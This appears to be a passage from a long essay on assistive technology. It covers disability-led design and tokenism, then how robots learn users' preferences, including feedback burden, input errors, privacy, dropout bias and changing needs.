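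In *Technoableism and future AI*, Shew (2021) suggests why designers keep making such things. Shew is a philosopher of technology who uses a prosthetic limb and hearing aids. She uses "technoableism" to mean the belief that technology is the solution to disability. This belief assumes that disability is always bad and that it is the individual's problem, unrelated to their surroundings or community. News reports spread the belief by interviewing device makers and carers but not disabled users.

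According to Shew, people are excited about exoskeletons partly because so many buildings and streets are still inaccessible. An exoskeleton that learns its wearer's favourite way of walking doesn't make them more accessible. It lets the wearer choose between ways of walking, but not between walking and using a wheelchair in a building with wider doors.

Shew also describes how others call people who object ungrateful, or dismiss them as one dissatisfied person who doesn't represent anybody else. A design team that treats complaints this way will learn nothing from them, even if it constantly collects feedback.

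Some designers try to understand disability by simulating it, for example by wearing a blindfold. Shew cites research showing that such exercises leave non-disabled people with a lower opinion of disabled people's competence. Mankoff and colleagues, who built software that makes a mouse behave as if someone with a motor impairment were using it, take a more favourable view. They value simulation as an easy way to catch obvious faults before asking disabled people to spend time on testing. But a simulation leaves out people's likes, feelings and workarounds. The volunteers who wore elastic bands to train the reach-predicting robot could show how far a restricted arm extends, but not what someone does after living with one for twenty years.

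### Independence and interdependence

Designers can also leave out good options because of how they define success. Assistive technology has traditionally aimed at independence, meaning that the user completes a task without help. In *Interdependence as a Frame for Assistive Technology Research and Design* (2018), Bennett, Brady and Branham proposed interdependence as a complementary aim. It means that people create access together, and that disabled people do a share of this work that others often overlook. Bennett and colleagues call it "one possible orientation" for design.

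Robot-assisted feeding shows how the list of options changes when disabled people set the problem. In *Design Principles for Robot-Assisted Feeding in Social Contexts* (Nanavati, Alves-Oliveira and colleagues, 2023), ten people who need help to eat watched videos of a feeding arm at a family meal, on a date and at brunch with friends. In some of the videos, the robot shared food with the other diners. One participant wanted the robot to do this because she would have fed her close friends herself if she had been able to. A team that thought only about getting food into the user's own mouth would not have included this option, and would not have discovered it by asking users how fast the fork should move.

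Another participant enjoyed alternating bites with the person feeding him, so a robot could make dinner less pleasant for him even as it made him more independent. Others had good reasons to want the robot. One could eat out only if a parent came too, and another felt pressure to chew faster whenever a carer held a fork in front of him.

Interdependence can be welcome or unwelcome. *From Autonomy to Sovereignty* (Jang, Carrington and Begel, 2026) analysed 90 papers on the social side of assistive technology and found both support that empowered people and reliance that others had forced on them. It suggests replacing the question "Can they do it?" with "Do they get to decide?" Someone who eats alone with a robot because the council has cut her carer's hours can manage the meal, but she had no say in the arrangement.

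Disability scholars disagree about the concept of interdependence. *Rethinking Interdependence in HCI* (Yildiz and Gerling, 2026) reviewed 70 computing research papers and found that many mentioned interdependence without defining it. It also reports a fear among disabled people that the word hides the difference between relying on others, as everyone does, and having to depend on arrangements that somebody else imposed, as disabled people often do.

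Yildiz and Gerling also cite an older disagreement about independence, which professionals tend to define as performing self-care and disabled people define as being in control of their lives. The occupational therapist who judged that the feeding arm had made Jonathan Ko less dependent was using the professional definition. By disabled people's definition, Ko could have been just as independent with a carer who fed him exactly as he asked.

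### Objections and replies

Some limits come from impairment whatever the setting. A ramp does not relieve the pain or exhaustion of the person using it. Mankoff and colleagues accept this, and write that if society alone creates disability, the experience of impairment hardly counts and medical treatment can seem irrelevant. They would use medical ideas to address physical pain and social ones to address exclusion.

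This weakens the social model but not the argument about missing options, because disabled people who set the problem can choose pain, and may be more likely to do so than professionals. In *Identification of clinically related requirements of a novel assistive device*, Gottlieb, Plotnik and colleagues (2019) gave questionnaires to 23 people with high spinal cord injuries and held a discussion with rehabilitation professionals. One professional mentioned that operating a computer could hurt, but only the list drawn from the users' answers included reducing neck and shoulder pain and fatigue.

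A second objection is that disabled people disagree. A lowered kerb lets a wheelchair through but removes the edge a blind person feels for with a cane. Even people with the same impairment may want different things. *Modeling Accessibility* (Mack, Martinez and colleagues, 2025) concludes that what is accessible to someone depends on their identity, their priorities, the situation and the techniques they already have.

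But a team without disabled members faces the same conflicts and is less likely to notice them. If nobody on the team uses a cane, the lowered kerb looks like a complete success. This is a good reason to involve more disabled people, but neither it nor the principle of "nothing about us without us" helps a team decide whose needs should take priority when they conflict.

The most practical objection is that people need aids now. Someone with a hospital appointment on Monday can't wait for society to rebuild the entrance, and few disability scholars would ask them to. Shew says that disabled people like and want technologies. Hamraie and Fritsch (2019), in *Crip Technoscience Manifesto*, go further and celebrate disabled people as inventors. They use "crip", a reclaimed insult, for the view that disability is a desirable part of the world, and they want people to be free to use or refuse technology.

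Some disabled people have made or adapted their own aids. Alice Loomer, a wheelchair user, repaired and improvised her equipment from household items and said this kept her out of nursing homes. A woman referred to as Cindy, who had several amputations, received the best rehabilitation technology available, found little use for it and made her own tools. These stories show that users can see options that professionals miss. They don't show how often home-made equipment works, and Loomer admitted that she may have failed as often as she succeeded. Many people also lack the time, money or strength to build their own equipment.

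So the two sides disagree less about whether to make devices than about who should choose which devices to make.

### From consultation to disability-led design

At the lowest level of involvement, a team consults disabled people and then makes the decisions itself. The study by Gottlieb and colleagues is a careful example, from a European project to let people control computers with their eye movements and brain waves. The 23 users described how they used computers, what got in the way and what they would improve.

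The questionnaires influenced the general requirements, such as working with ordinary email programs and web browsers. But the project had already settled on eye movements and brain waves, and the requirements specific to those methods came entirely from the professionals and published research. One requirement, from the professionals, was that the device should look as "normal" as possible. The users might have agreed, or they might have preferred a conspicuous device that hurt less.

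The professionals also raised a valuable point missing from the users' list. One described a patient who could not check her bank balance without revealing her code to her carer, and the group asked for a way to log in without help. Consulting users does not replace professional knowledge, especially if the questionnaire has no questions about privacy.

A community researcher has more influence. Tyler Schrenk, who was paralysed from the neck down, helped create the videos and led the interviews for Nanavati and colleagues' study of social dining. He also joined five of the ten meetings where the researchers decided how to interpret what people had said, and he co-wrote the paper. Nanavati and colleagues say that an equal partnership requires sharing power, resources, credit, results and knowledge.

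Mankoff and colleagues set a similar standard, that disabled people collaborate on everything from defining the problem to publishing the results. Schrenk's role met most of it, though probably not the part about defining the problem, since he had been taking part in the laboratory's studies since 2019 and joined a group that already worked on feeding arms. He also spent an average of one hour a week on the project. Still, the team concluded that a robot cannot and should not solve some of the difficulties of eating in company, a concession missing from most robotics papers.

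In disability-led design, disabled people choose the problem and run the project. Ralf Hotchkiss, an engineer who uses a wheelchair, was looking for better wheelchair designs in Nicaragua in the 1980s when he met four young men who shared one chair. It had broken in 20 places, and they had welded it back together stronger than before. Hotchkiss began working with them. Whirlwind Wheelchair International, which grew out of his travels, makes low-cost designs that anyone can copy and that owners should be able to maintain for life. The designers put repair first because they had lived with a chair that kept breaking.

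Luke Anderson, a structural engineer in Toronto, was frustrated by shops he could not enter in his wheelchair. In 2011 he designed a portable wooden ramp and gave 13 to local businesses. By 2019, his StopGap Foundation had distributed more than 1,200. A portable ramp won't get anyone up a flight of stairs, but for a single step at a shop door it costs less than a climbing wheelchair and works for every wheelchair user who comes by.

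Hamraie and Fritsch tell both stories to show what disabled designers can do, and they don't compare these projects with ones led by other people. The number of ramps distributed may also be higher than the number in use, since some may be sitting in stockrooms.

### What tokenism looks like

A project can claim to involve disabled people closely while giving them no influence. In the CASTAC essay, Jackson calls the phrase "Thank you for your feedback" a warning sign, because the critic gets no say in what happens next. Titles such as "co-designer" and "user-expert" are another warning sign. In Jackson's experience, people with hyphenated titles often go unpaid and have no decision-making power.

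The essay describes ThisAbles, an award-winning IKEA project to make furniture more accessible. Eldar Yusupov, a disabled copywriter at an advertising agency, came up with the idea and fought for it, but the marketing campaign presented him as a user. Hamraie and Fritsch describe a charity that makes the same division between users and designers, calling disabled people "need knowers" and the non-disabled designers and engineers "solution experts".

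Job titles and photographs are poor evidence that disabled people were involved in a project. More useful questions are when they joined, who controlled the budget, and what changed because of them. If the researchers can't name a decision that disabled people altered, disabled people probably had little involvement, though they may simply have agreed with the plan. The clearest sign of influence would be a project that stopped because disabled people said it wasn't worth doing. Such projects seldom lead to a paper, so published research may make involvement look more harmonious than it is.

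### How far one person can speak for others

Even community researchers with real power can't represent everyone. Mankoff and colleagues still recommend working closely with one or a few disabled people over a long period, partly because recruiting and testing many is so hard. These partners can expose assumptions that seem obviously false to them but not to the designers, and they can say where a team needs more data.

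One or two community researchers will probably notice a fault that affects most users, but they could easily miss one that affects a minority. If a design causes trouble for 10% of its users, one randomly chosen user has a 10% chance of being among them, and two have a 19% chance of including at least one. With ten people the chance is 65%, and it takes 22 to reach 90%.

The calculation underestimates how many problems a team can learn about from someone like Schrenk, who knew about many besides his own because he ran an organisation that connected people with assistive technology. It also overestimates how much a team can learn from people who resemble each other. Nanavati and colleagues recruited their ten participants mainly through Schrenk's connections. Eight were men, eight lived at home, and the oldest was 58. A team could hear from all ten and still learn little about the problems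 of an 85-year-old woman with dementia in a nursing home.

Jackson writes that "lived experience is not enough" and credits Haagaard and Williams with making sense of Jackson's own. A person may know that a device is wrong for them without knowing whether the cause is the device, the building or the way others treat them. Disabled people's organisations and disabled scholars have compared many such experiences, so they can contribute knowledge that a newly recruited participant lacks.

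One person is enough to show that a design excludes somebody, but a team still needs a larger and more varied sample to find out how many others it excludes.

### Does involvement keep devices in use?

There is little direct evidence that disabled people are more likely to keep a device if they were involved in designing it. Phillips and Zhao found that people abandoned devices more often when their opinions had been ignored during selection, but this finding is about choosing among finished products. Gottlieb and colleagues mention a lack of involvement as one possible reason for abandonment rates of up to 60%. They expect their method to produce a more suitable device, but their study ends with a list of requirements, before anyone had a device to keep or abandon. The reviews by Jang and colleagues and by Yildiz and Gerling examine how researchers think about disability and don't measure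 how long people use what researchers build.

One comparison went against involving disabled people. Mankoff and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that compared four ways of finding accessibility problems in web pages: automated tools, designers who had read a summary of the accessibility guidelines, designers who also had a screen reader, and blind people who tested the pages at home. The designers with screen readers did consistently well, while the blind testers were less effective. The researchers attribute this to their own failure to tell the blind testers how thorough to be.

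The result shows that badly organised involvement of disabled people can help less than a trained designer with the right tool. But everyone in the experiment was looking for faults in existing pages. Nobody asked the blind testers whether those pages were worth fixing or what they would rather have had, the questions on which disability scholars expect them to contribute most.

A trial of long-term use would have to randomise design teams, all with the same money and time. Half the teams would let disabled people choose the problem and control the budget, and the other half would consult them in the usual way. The devices would go to people who had no part in designing them, since anyone who helps to build a device has extra reasons to keep it. Researchers would follow these people for two years and record whether those who stopped using their device did so because they had recovered or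 because it had failed them.

Such a trial would be very large. Suppose involvement reduces abandonment from 30% to 20%. If users' outcomes were independent, the trial would need about 290 users in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. But people who use the same device encounter the same faults, so their outcomes are correlated. If each team's device has 30 users and the correlation is only 0.05, each group would need about 710 users, or 24 design teams. Few funders would pay for a trial with 48 teams.

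A smaller experiment could test the argument about missing options more directly. A panel of disabled people and a panel of non-disabled engineers would each list options for the same need, on the same budget. The same learning algorithm would then find the best option on each list for each new user, who would take both home. If people were still using the disabled panel's options a year later but had dropped the engineers', the difference would come from the lists, since the same algorithm chose from both.

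Both studies would have to measure more than device use. If the disabled panel asked for a ramp, users would have no device to take home or abandon, so the researchers would need to find out whether those users were getting into the building.

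## How much feedback a user can afford to give

Even if a system offers the right options, the user still has to answer its questions. Answering takes time, physical effort and attention, and can leave a person exhausted. Together, these make up the feedback burden. Engineers often count questions instead of measuring this burden, but one question can take a second or a minute, depending on what the user has to watch and how they answer.

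The kitchen study by Shankar and colleagues measured the burden of three ways of asking. Ten adults with paralysis watched videos of a mobile robot fetching things for a meal. The researchers wanted to know how fast each person thought it should move, how far away it should stay and how often it should notify them. Everyone used all three methods, in varying order:

- A questionnaire, on which they chose settings for seven situations, took 4 minutes 10 seconds on average.
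- Free comments, spoken or typed, took 6 minutes 16 seconds.
- Exhaustive pairwise comparison required 153 answers. The researchers stopped everyone after 30 minutes, when participants had given about 41.

Each comparison took about 44 seconds, so at that pace all 153 would have taken about 112 minutes. They would probably have taken longer, since tired people slow down. Participants also rated commenting as less work than comparing in every respect.

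### Which method suits which user

The comparisons did badly partly because the researchers asked about every pair, which active querying is designed to avoid. Shankar and colleagues argue that even active querying is too demanding for people with severe impairments, but they did not test it.

A rough calculation suggests that the amount of feedback needed depends on how much a person's preferences change between situations. Suppose the robot has 27 combinations of settings, like the feeding arm in the earlier example. If someone wants the same combination throughout the task, five well-chosen comparisons could find it in under four minutes. If they want an unrelated combination in each of the seven situations, they would need at least 34 comparisons, or about 25 minutes. Most people probably have a general preference with a few exceptions, so they would be nearer the lower figure. Both figures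 assume that the user makes no mistakes.

The questionnaire weakens the case for free comments because it was the quickest method and caused little strain. Shankar and colleagues reply that researchers have to write a new questionnaire for every robot and task, whereas people can comment on anything. But avoiding that work saves more time for researchers than for users. The study also did not compare the robot behaviour that each method would have produced. Participants approved of the settings derived from their comments, but they might have approved of the questionnaire's settings too, so it is unclear what they gained by spending the extra two minutes on comments.

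Participants watched videos of the robot rather than sitting next to it, and a researcher controlled its arm remotely so that it always performed well. Shankar and colleagues cite evidence that people react similarly to videos and real robots if the task is simple. But the difference matters for measuring burden, because a real robot would have to fetch the plate twice for every comparison, so comparing would take even longer.

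The choice of participants matters more. All ten could speak or type, and their average score for communication and thinking was 33.9 out of 35. Their comments averaged 73 words. Waller gives a rate of two words per minute for single-switch users, so a comment of that length would take one of them more than 36 minutes. In that time, the same person could answer about 50 comparisons at the study's pace, with one press each. The method that took these ten people the least effort could therefore be the most tiring for someone else.

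### Measuring the burden

Shankar and colleagues measured workload with the NASA Task Load Index (NASA-TLX), a set of rating scales that Sandra Hart and Lowell Staveland published in 1988. People rate a task's mental demand, physical demand and time pressure, how well they performed, how hard they worked and how frustrated they felt. These ratings can show differences in workload that completion times miss. For example, commenting took two minutes longer than the questionnaire, but participants found it less demanding mentally and physically.

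*To Ask or Not To Ask* (Banerjee, Jenamani and colleagues, 2024) describes the ratings as subjective and cites criticism of how researchers combine them into one score. A rating of 4 is higher than a rating of 2 but doesn't necessarily mean twice as much work, and nobody knows how many points of frustration equal a point of physical demand.

Fatigue can also outlast the task that caused it. One participant in the kitchen study commented on the robot straight after the half-hour of comparisons and was still exhausted. This person's ratings raised the average effort and frustration scores for commenting, so those scores partly reflected the burden of the comparisons. Without this participant, commenting scored lower than the questionnaire on both measures. Fatigue could also last into the evening, when no researcher is there to measure it.

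People's workload ratings may also depend on what they are used to. Someone who spends all day giving instructions to carers may hardly notice a few more questions from a robot. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this as one reason a participant with multiple sclerosis gave their robot low workload ratings no matter how often it asked for help. Researchers could get a fuller picture by also recording how many answers people give before they choose to stop, and how they feel the next day.

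### When the system records the wrong answer

The Bradley–Terry rule allows for people who are unsure what they want, but it does not distinguish them from people who know what they want and press the wrong button. Many disabled people answer through a switch, an eye tracker or a breath-operated tube, and a tremor or spasm can easily produce an answer they didn't intend.

Suppose a user prefers a slow approach to a fast one by 1 point of reward, and so would choose it 73.1% of the time. Their switch works properly for 80% of answers and registers a random answer for the other 20%. The system records "slow" with probability

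0.8 × 0.731 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.685

Applying the Bradley–Terry rule in reverse, the algorithm infers a reward difference of

ln(0.685/0.315) ≈ 0.78

The user's preference is worth 1 point, but the algorithm puts it at 0.78. It mistakes tremor for indifference.

The algorithm underestimates strong preferences the most. If a user prefers the slow approach by 3 points, it infers a difference of only 1.83. However strong the preference, the inferred difference cannot exceed 2.2 points, because the switch gets at least 10% of the answers wrong.

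Uneven shrinking can change what the robot does. Suppose the fast approach frightens the user, which lowers its score by 3 points, but keeps the food warm and lets them keep pace with their friends, which add 1.3 points each. The slow approach is then better by 0.4 points. If the algorithm estimates each value from separate comparisons made with the faulty switch, it gets 1.83 for the fright and 0.99 for each advantage. The two advantages now total 1.98, which is more than the fright, so the robot chooses the fast approach.

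Errors also mean more questions, so people who find answering hardest have to answer more of them. With 27 possible settings, the faulty switch raises the minimum from about 30 answers to about 47.

An algorithm that knows the error rate can correct its estimates. If the Bradley–Terry rule gives an answer probability p, the algorithm should expect to record that answer with probability 0.8p + 0.1. It then recovers the full 1 point. But the correction doesn't restore the lost information, so the user still has to give 47 answers. Someone also has to measure the error rate, perhaps by asking the user to press a particular button a few dozen times, which adds to the user's work.

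Engineers test algorithms on simulated users who make mistakes. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) describes one common method, which reverses each answer with a fixed probability. This is a reasonable model of a faulty switch, but not of someone whose hand becomes less steady with every answer. For that person, an error rate measured at the start of a session will be too low by the end.

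### Robots that choose when to ask

If answering takes effort, a robot should ask only when the answer is worth it. In *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010) studied how people react to a robot's questions. Twenty-four people taught a humanoid robot called Simon to recognise figures made from two paper shapes, such as a house made from a pink triangle above a square. Each person taught Simon under four conditions: it asked nothing, asked after every example, asked only when the person's examples were no longer teaching it much, or asked only when the person invited a question.

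Questions helped Simon learn. Without them, only 6 of the 24 people taught it exactly the right rule, because it was hard to keep track of which combinations they had shown. All three ways of questioning worked about equally well, but some people felt bombarded when Simon asked constantly. Asked to choose between inviting questions and letting Simon decide when to ask, two-thirds of people preferred to invite them.

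The questions reduced the number of examples Simon needed, but did not significantly reduce the time people spent teaching. Teachers often carried on after Simon had learned the rule because they couldn't tell that it had. To save users time, engineers therefore need to show them when the system has learned enough. Simon also asked some questions it could already have answered, which people often noticed and ignored.

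Everyone taught Simon by moving paper shapes around a table, which many users of assistive robots could not do. Those users might care even more about controlling when the robot asks questions, because they could save the questions for when they had energy, though inviting a question also takes effort.

Banerjee and colleagues built a feeding robot that weighs the benefit of asking its user a question against the burden of answering. The robot can pick up a piece of food in six ways, or ask the user which to use. It compares a pessimistic estimate for its best method with an optimistic estimate for the second best. Suppose the best method is expected to work 70% of the time but might work only 60%, while the second best is expected to work 60% of the time but might work 75%. If the robot chooses the best method without asking, it risks losing 15 percentage points. It asks for help only if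 this risk is greater than the user's predicted workload multiplied by a weight, so here it would ask if that product were 0.10 but not if it were 0.20.

To predict workload, the researchers ran an online study with 14 people with mobility limitations, three occupational therapists who imitated the effects of a stroke, and 89 people without such limitations. Participants answered a robot's questions for about an hour and a half, sometimes while doing sums or transcribing a video. They rated their workload after every question. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average was 0.40 for the disabled people and therapists and 0.36 for everyone else.

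This small gap made a large difference in simulation. The robot asked about 87% of the foods when its workload model was based on people without limitations, but only 33% when the model was based on the disabled people and therapists. Its average score for picking up food fell by about half, from 0.67 to 0.34, barely above the 0.29 of a robot that never asked. These simulations tested only two foods, banana and carrot, and the results varied considerably from run to run.

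The workload model may also exaggerate the difference between the groups. The researchers asked disabled participants how mentally or physically demanding each question was, but asked people without limitations only about mental demand, so part of the gap may come from the wording. The model then magnified this gap, predicting that if a robot asked about everything, workload would fall during the session for people without limitations and rise to the maximum for disabled people.

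In a trial with a real robot, the selective version succeeded 26% more often than one that never asked, and raised workload 47% less than one that always asked. Sensibly, it usually asked about banana, which is soft and hard to skewer, and picked up carrot and melon without asking. However, the participant with multiple sclerosis was the only disabled person among the 19, so the trial can't show how many questions would suit most of the robot's intended users. Letting each person set the weight would be safer than inferring it from other people's ratings.

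### Learning without asking

A system can also avoid asking questions by inferring what the user wants from their behaviour. WAFFLE, which predicts when someone will want their next bite, uses a motion sensor on a pair of glasses and a microphone worn against the throat to pick up chewing, swallowing, talking and head movements. Twice a second, it estimates the time until the next bite, and the robot moves the food closer or stops.

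Padmanabha and colleagues tested WAFFLE with 15 people without impairments. When they ate alone, 13 said the timing was right, compared with nine for a robot that waited for them to open their mouths. Two people with motor impairments then tried it at home, for 12 bites each, and also liked it. One said, "I didn't have to think about it", and preferred it to carers who watched the television instead of her.

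People were happy with the timing even though the predictions were not very accurate. At best, the robot's decisions to move or stop matched people's button presses about 70% of the time. Its estimates of the time until the next bite were off by 2.83 seconds on average, compared with 3.25 seconds for always guessing the average time. There is usually more than one good moment for a bite, so a small mistake does little harm. The same accuracy would be unacceptable for judging whether someone had finished swallowing.

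Some mistakes arose because the same behaviour can mean different things. WAFFLE pauses when the user talks, but one participant wanted to keep eating and objected that "i can talk with food in my mouth". Another felt the robot was smothering them with food when they wanted to talk. The robot also stopped when some people opened their mouths as the food arrived, so for the home trial the researchers made it finish the movement once it was within 5 centimetres of the mouth. It kept its other safety features, but within that distance the user could no longer stop it by talking or turning their head.

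WAFFLE may also work less well for people who move differently from those it was trained on. Its training data came from people without impairments, whom the researchers strapped into a wheelchair to restrict their movement. Large head movements make the robot pause, so someone with involuntary movements might wait a long time for each bite. They could try to hold still, but then giving feedback would take effort again.

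Inferring preferences also means collecting data the user might never have volunteered. Padmanabha and colleagues describe the sensors as privacy-preserving because the throat microphone doesn't pick up speech in the room. That protects the user's companions more than the user. The researchers also suggest using the sensors to track how much someone eats or detect choking. A choking alarm could save a life, but a care manager could use a record of every meal to criticise what a person eats.

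The way someone uses a mouse or keyboard can reveal a lot about their health. *Who Should Have Access to my Pointing Data?* (2018) cites research that used typing as an early indicator of Parkinson's disease. It examines software that monitors how well people point at things on a screen and adapts to them. The older adults interviewed had trouble pointing and were positive about such software, but had strong views about who should see their data and how others should use it.

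*Exploring Older Adults' Attitudes Towards Privacy of Adaptive Assistive Technologies* reports interviews with eight people with essential tremor, six of whom took part in further activities six months later. In *Using a participatory activities toolkit to elicit privacy expectations* (2020), six older adults had conflicting views about letting the software collect their data. The three publications seem to describe overlapping research, so these findings may come from only eight people.

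People who need such software to use a computer can't easily refuse its terms. McDonald, Massey and Hamidi, in *AI-Enhanced Adaptive Assistive Technologies*, warn that the privacy risks are especially serious for people who are vulnerable in several ways at once. *Decoding the Privacy Policies of Assistive Technologies* argues that nobody should have to choose between a working device and privacy, and asks companies to distinguish essential data from the rest. WAFFLE could do this fairly easily because it bases each prediction on one second of data, so it could delete the recording almost at once unless the user wanted to keep it.

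### Feedback as unpaid work

Disabled people already do a lot of work to make technology usable, and even five minutes of questions to improve a robot adds to it. Branham and Kane (2015), in *The Invisible Work of Accessibility*, studied blind people who worked alongside sighted colleagues. Many workplaces used inaccessible software, so blind employees had to create their own workarounds. Colleagues and managers often did not notice this extra work, which led to misunderstandings about how productive the blind employees were.

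*Cripping AI* (2026) calls such effort "crip labor", which includes arranging accommodations and dealing with the emotional strain of doing so. The paper presents accessibility as ongoing work that disabled people take part in, and warns that some ways of improving AI can shift more of this work onto them. Preference learning can do this, because it may save a therapist a visit or an engineer an afternoon of adjustments by having the user supply the missing information.

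Researchers usually pay people for their feedback, but manufacturers don't. Banerjee and colleagues paid their disabled participants $20 an hour to answer a robot's questions. At that rate, the full set of comparisons in the kitchen study would have cost about $37 per person. If a manufacturer pools its users' answers, as Widex did with its customers' saved hearing-aid programs, those unpaid users also help improve a product that they or their insurer have already bought.

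Some people enjoy giving feedback. Several of Simon's teachers said its questions were fun to answer, and *Cripping AI* mentions the trust and pleasure that can come from creating access together. People may not mind a question if they can see the robot improve as a result, but it may bother them a great deal after a morning of explaining their needs to a new carer and a wheelchair repair service.

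### Who drops out of the data

If giving feedback is tiring, the people who tire most easily will give the least. This can distort the default settings of any system that pools its users' feedback.

Suppose a feeding robot has 100 users. Fifty tire easily and answer 10 questions each, and 80% of this group want a long pause between bites. The other fifty answer 40 questions each, and 30% of this group want a long pause. Overall, 55% of users want the long pause. But the users who tire easily supply a fifth of the answers, so only 40% of the answers are for the long pause, and the manufacturer makes the short pause the default. The users who tire easily are then more likely to need to correct the robot.

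Giving each user equal weight would solve the problem in this example. But if the users who tire easily gave up before answering anything, neither equal weighting nor more answers from everyone else would help. Similarly, if a single user gives feedback only when they feel well, the robot learns only how they like to eat on their better days.

Fear, as well as fatigue, can stop people from giving feedback. For *The Accessibility Paradox*, Marathe and Piper (2025) interviewed 20 blind and low-vision people in the technology industry. One wondered whether blind employees gave honest feedback or were "too afraid to lose their jobs". Someone who relies on a clinic or insurer for their device may be just as reluctant to complain about it.

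Studies of feedback burden can also exclude the people it affects most. The kitchen study, for example, left out anyone who couldn't speak or type. Leaving out people who find answering very difficult makes almost any method look easier than it is.

Some learning systems treat a lack of feedback as approval. A trainable hearing aid keeps its current setting when the user stops turning the dial, whether they are satisfied or have given up. To find out how common each reason is, researchers would need to ask people why they stopped, and report how many declined or stopped, how many answers they had given and what input device they used. If someone is tired of answering questions, a therapist could ask them at their next scheduled visit.

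## What happens when needs and preferences change

A user's answer can be out of date six months after they give it. Changed needs are one factor associated with abandonment. Petrie and colleagues distinguish permanent, temporary and fluctuating changes, and health researchers have described another kind, in which people's own standards change. A system that copes well with one kind of change can still cope badly with another.

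### Four kinds of change

A lasting change can be a decline or a recovery. Macular degeneration gradually destroys central vision, so a magnifier that is strong enough this year may be too weak next year. The stroke patients who stopped using walkers because they could walk better had recovered. In either case, the old settings are unlikely to be useful again.

After a temporary change, the old needs come back. Someone with Parkinson's disease may have a stronger tremor until a doctor adjusts their medication. Cursor-control software that ignores small hand movements would help in the meantime, but it would make the cursor sluggish once the new dose worked. The software should therefore keep the old settings for later.

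Some needs fluctuate. People with dyslexia can have more trouble spelling when they are tired or stressed, so a writing aid might need to offer more help in the afternoon than in the morning.

When a person's standards change, they may judge the same situation differently. Health researchers call this response shift. For example, people who receive a cochlear implant may later change their view of how well they heard before the operation.

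### Response shift

The term "response shift" comes from education research. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* (Vanier, Oort and colleagues, 2021) describes a course designed to make people less dogmatic. Participants rated themselves as more dogmatic afterwards, although in interviews they described the course as beneficial. In 1979 George Howard and colleagues suggested that the course had changed what participants counted as dogmatic. They proposed asking people afterwards to rate their earlier selves again, a method now called the then-test.

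Mirjam Sprangers and Carolyn Schwartz gave the definition that most health researchers start from in 1999. They defined response shift as a change in the meaning of a person's self-evaluation, with three possible causes:

- Recalibration changes the person's internal scale. Someone who rates their back pain at 5 out of 10 may rate the same pain at 3 after a kidney stone has shown them what severe pain feels like.
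- Reprioritisation changes what matters most. After a crash that leaves lasting difficulty with movement, good relationships may come to matter more to someone's quality of life than physical ability does.
- Reconceptualisation changes what the question means. After a period of depression, someone may start to count exhaustion as part of their mental health.

In *Response shift in hearing related quality of life after cochlear implantation*, Brill, Stark and colleagues (2023) gave 17 adults a questionnaire about hearing and quality of life, scored out of 100. The participants averaged 52.3 before surgery and 67.7 after at least six months with the implant. For the then-test, they switched the implant off and answered again as they would have done before the operation, this time averaging 59.3.

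The implant therefore seems to have raised the score by 15.3 points if we take each answer at face value, but by only 8.4 if people judge both states by their later standard. The difference was largest for social life, where response shift accounted for 11.5 of the 19 points gained. For basic sound perception, such as noticing everyday noises, it accounted for only 3.5 of 19.2 points and was not statistically significant. People's standards seem to have changed more for how hearing affected their lives than for what they could hear.

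Some participants may have rated the silence they were in at the time rather than the hearing they remembered. Brill and colleagues reply that surgery usually destroys any remaining natural hearing, so the silence should have seemed worse than their earlier hearing. But people may also describe their hearing as especially bad just before an operation, and the study had no comparison group. Two other people declined the then-test because they could not remember their earlier hearing well enough.

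Researchers who look for response shift tend to find it. *Response shifting*, a review of 14 studies that used interviews and similar methods, reports that researchers inferred it in all 14 but noted possible alternative explanations in 10.

Recalibration is a problem for a system that learns from ratings, because a 3 this year may mean the same as a 5 last year. Pairwise comparisons mostly avoid this problem, since the user judges both motions at the same moment and by the same standard, but reprioritisation still affects them. Someone new to a feeding arm may care most about finishing a meal before it goes cold, and a year later may care more about being able to talk between bites. Their answers would then reverse even though their body and the arm had stayed the same.

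### Old answers and new needs

Suppose a feeding arm has asked its user 100 times whether they prefer a slow or a fast approach, and the user has always picked slow. Their swallowing then improves, and from then on they always pick fast. If the arm counts every answer equally, it will not switch until the user has given 101 new answers. At the pace of the kitchen study, where each comparison took about 44 seconds, that would take about 74 minutes.

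The arm can adapt faster by gradually forgetting. Suppose the latest answer has a weight of 1 and each older answer counts 5% less than the one after it. After n new answers, the two sides weigh

new answers: (1 − 0.95ⁿ)/0.05

old answers: 0.95ⁿ × (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰)/0.05

After 13 new answers, the old ones still outweigh them by 10.2 to 9.7. The 14th reverses those totals, so the arm switches after about ten minutes of answering. The result is the same on average if the user sometimes makes mistakes, as long as mistakes are equally common before and after the change.

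Faster forgetting comes at a price:

| How much less each older answer counts | New answers needed to reverse 100 old ones | Most that all answers can weigh together |
|---|---|---|
| No less | 101 | No limit |
| 1% | 49 | 100 |
| 5% | 14 | 20 |
| 20% | 4 | 5 |

With 5% forgetting, the total weight of the arm's evidence never exceeds that of 20 new answers, even if the user has given thousands. The random error in its estimate is also about 60% larger than if it counted 100 answers equally. With 20% forgetting, four accidental presses in a row would reverse a preference that the user had expressed 100 times. People with a tremor are more likely to press the wrong button, so they need slower forgetting, but their needs may also change quickly.

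Engineers also have to decide whether older answers should count for less with each new answer or with each passing day. If it happens with each new answer, someone who rarely answers because it is exhausting will be stuck with outdated settings the longest. If it happens with each day, the same person may come home from a month in hospital to find that the arm has lost most of the preferences they gave it.

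Neither equal weighting nor forgetting handles needs that change with the time of day. Suppose the user gives ten answers every morning, all for fast, and ten every evening, all for slow. With equal weighting, the totals balance and the arm registers no preference about speed, even though the user has a strong preference at each time of day. With 5% forgetting, the arm ends each morning favouring fast, so it starts the evening with the wrong preference. It then takes five answers to switch to slow, and another five the next morning to switch back.

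The arm needs the time of day as an input to learn one preference for mornings and another for evenings, but this split halves the number of answers behind each estimate. Time of day is also only a stand-in for fatigue, and after a bad night the user may be as tired in the morning as on a usual evening. A button marked "tired" might work better than either a clock or a sensor, because the user already knows how they feel.

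Even when a user's answers have clearly changed, it may be unclear whether the system should follow the new ones. In *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025), people made moral decisions over several sessions, and some took fewer features of each case into account in later sessions. If they were putting in less effort, an AI system should learn from their earlier, more careful decisions. But people often work out what they want by making choices, and if that happened here, the later decisions would be the better guide. Similarly, a feeding-arm user whose answers no longer depend on stopping distance may have discovered that the distance doesn't matter to them, or may just be tired of the questions.

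### When the user and the machine both learn

A user's needs can change for reasons unrelated to the system, but people also adapt to their devices. If a device adapts to its user at the same time, which engineers call co-adaptation, each is learning about something that keeps changing.

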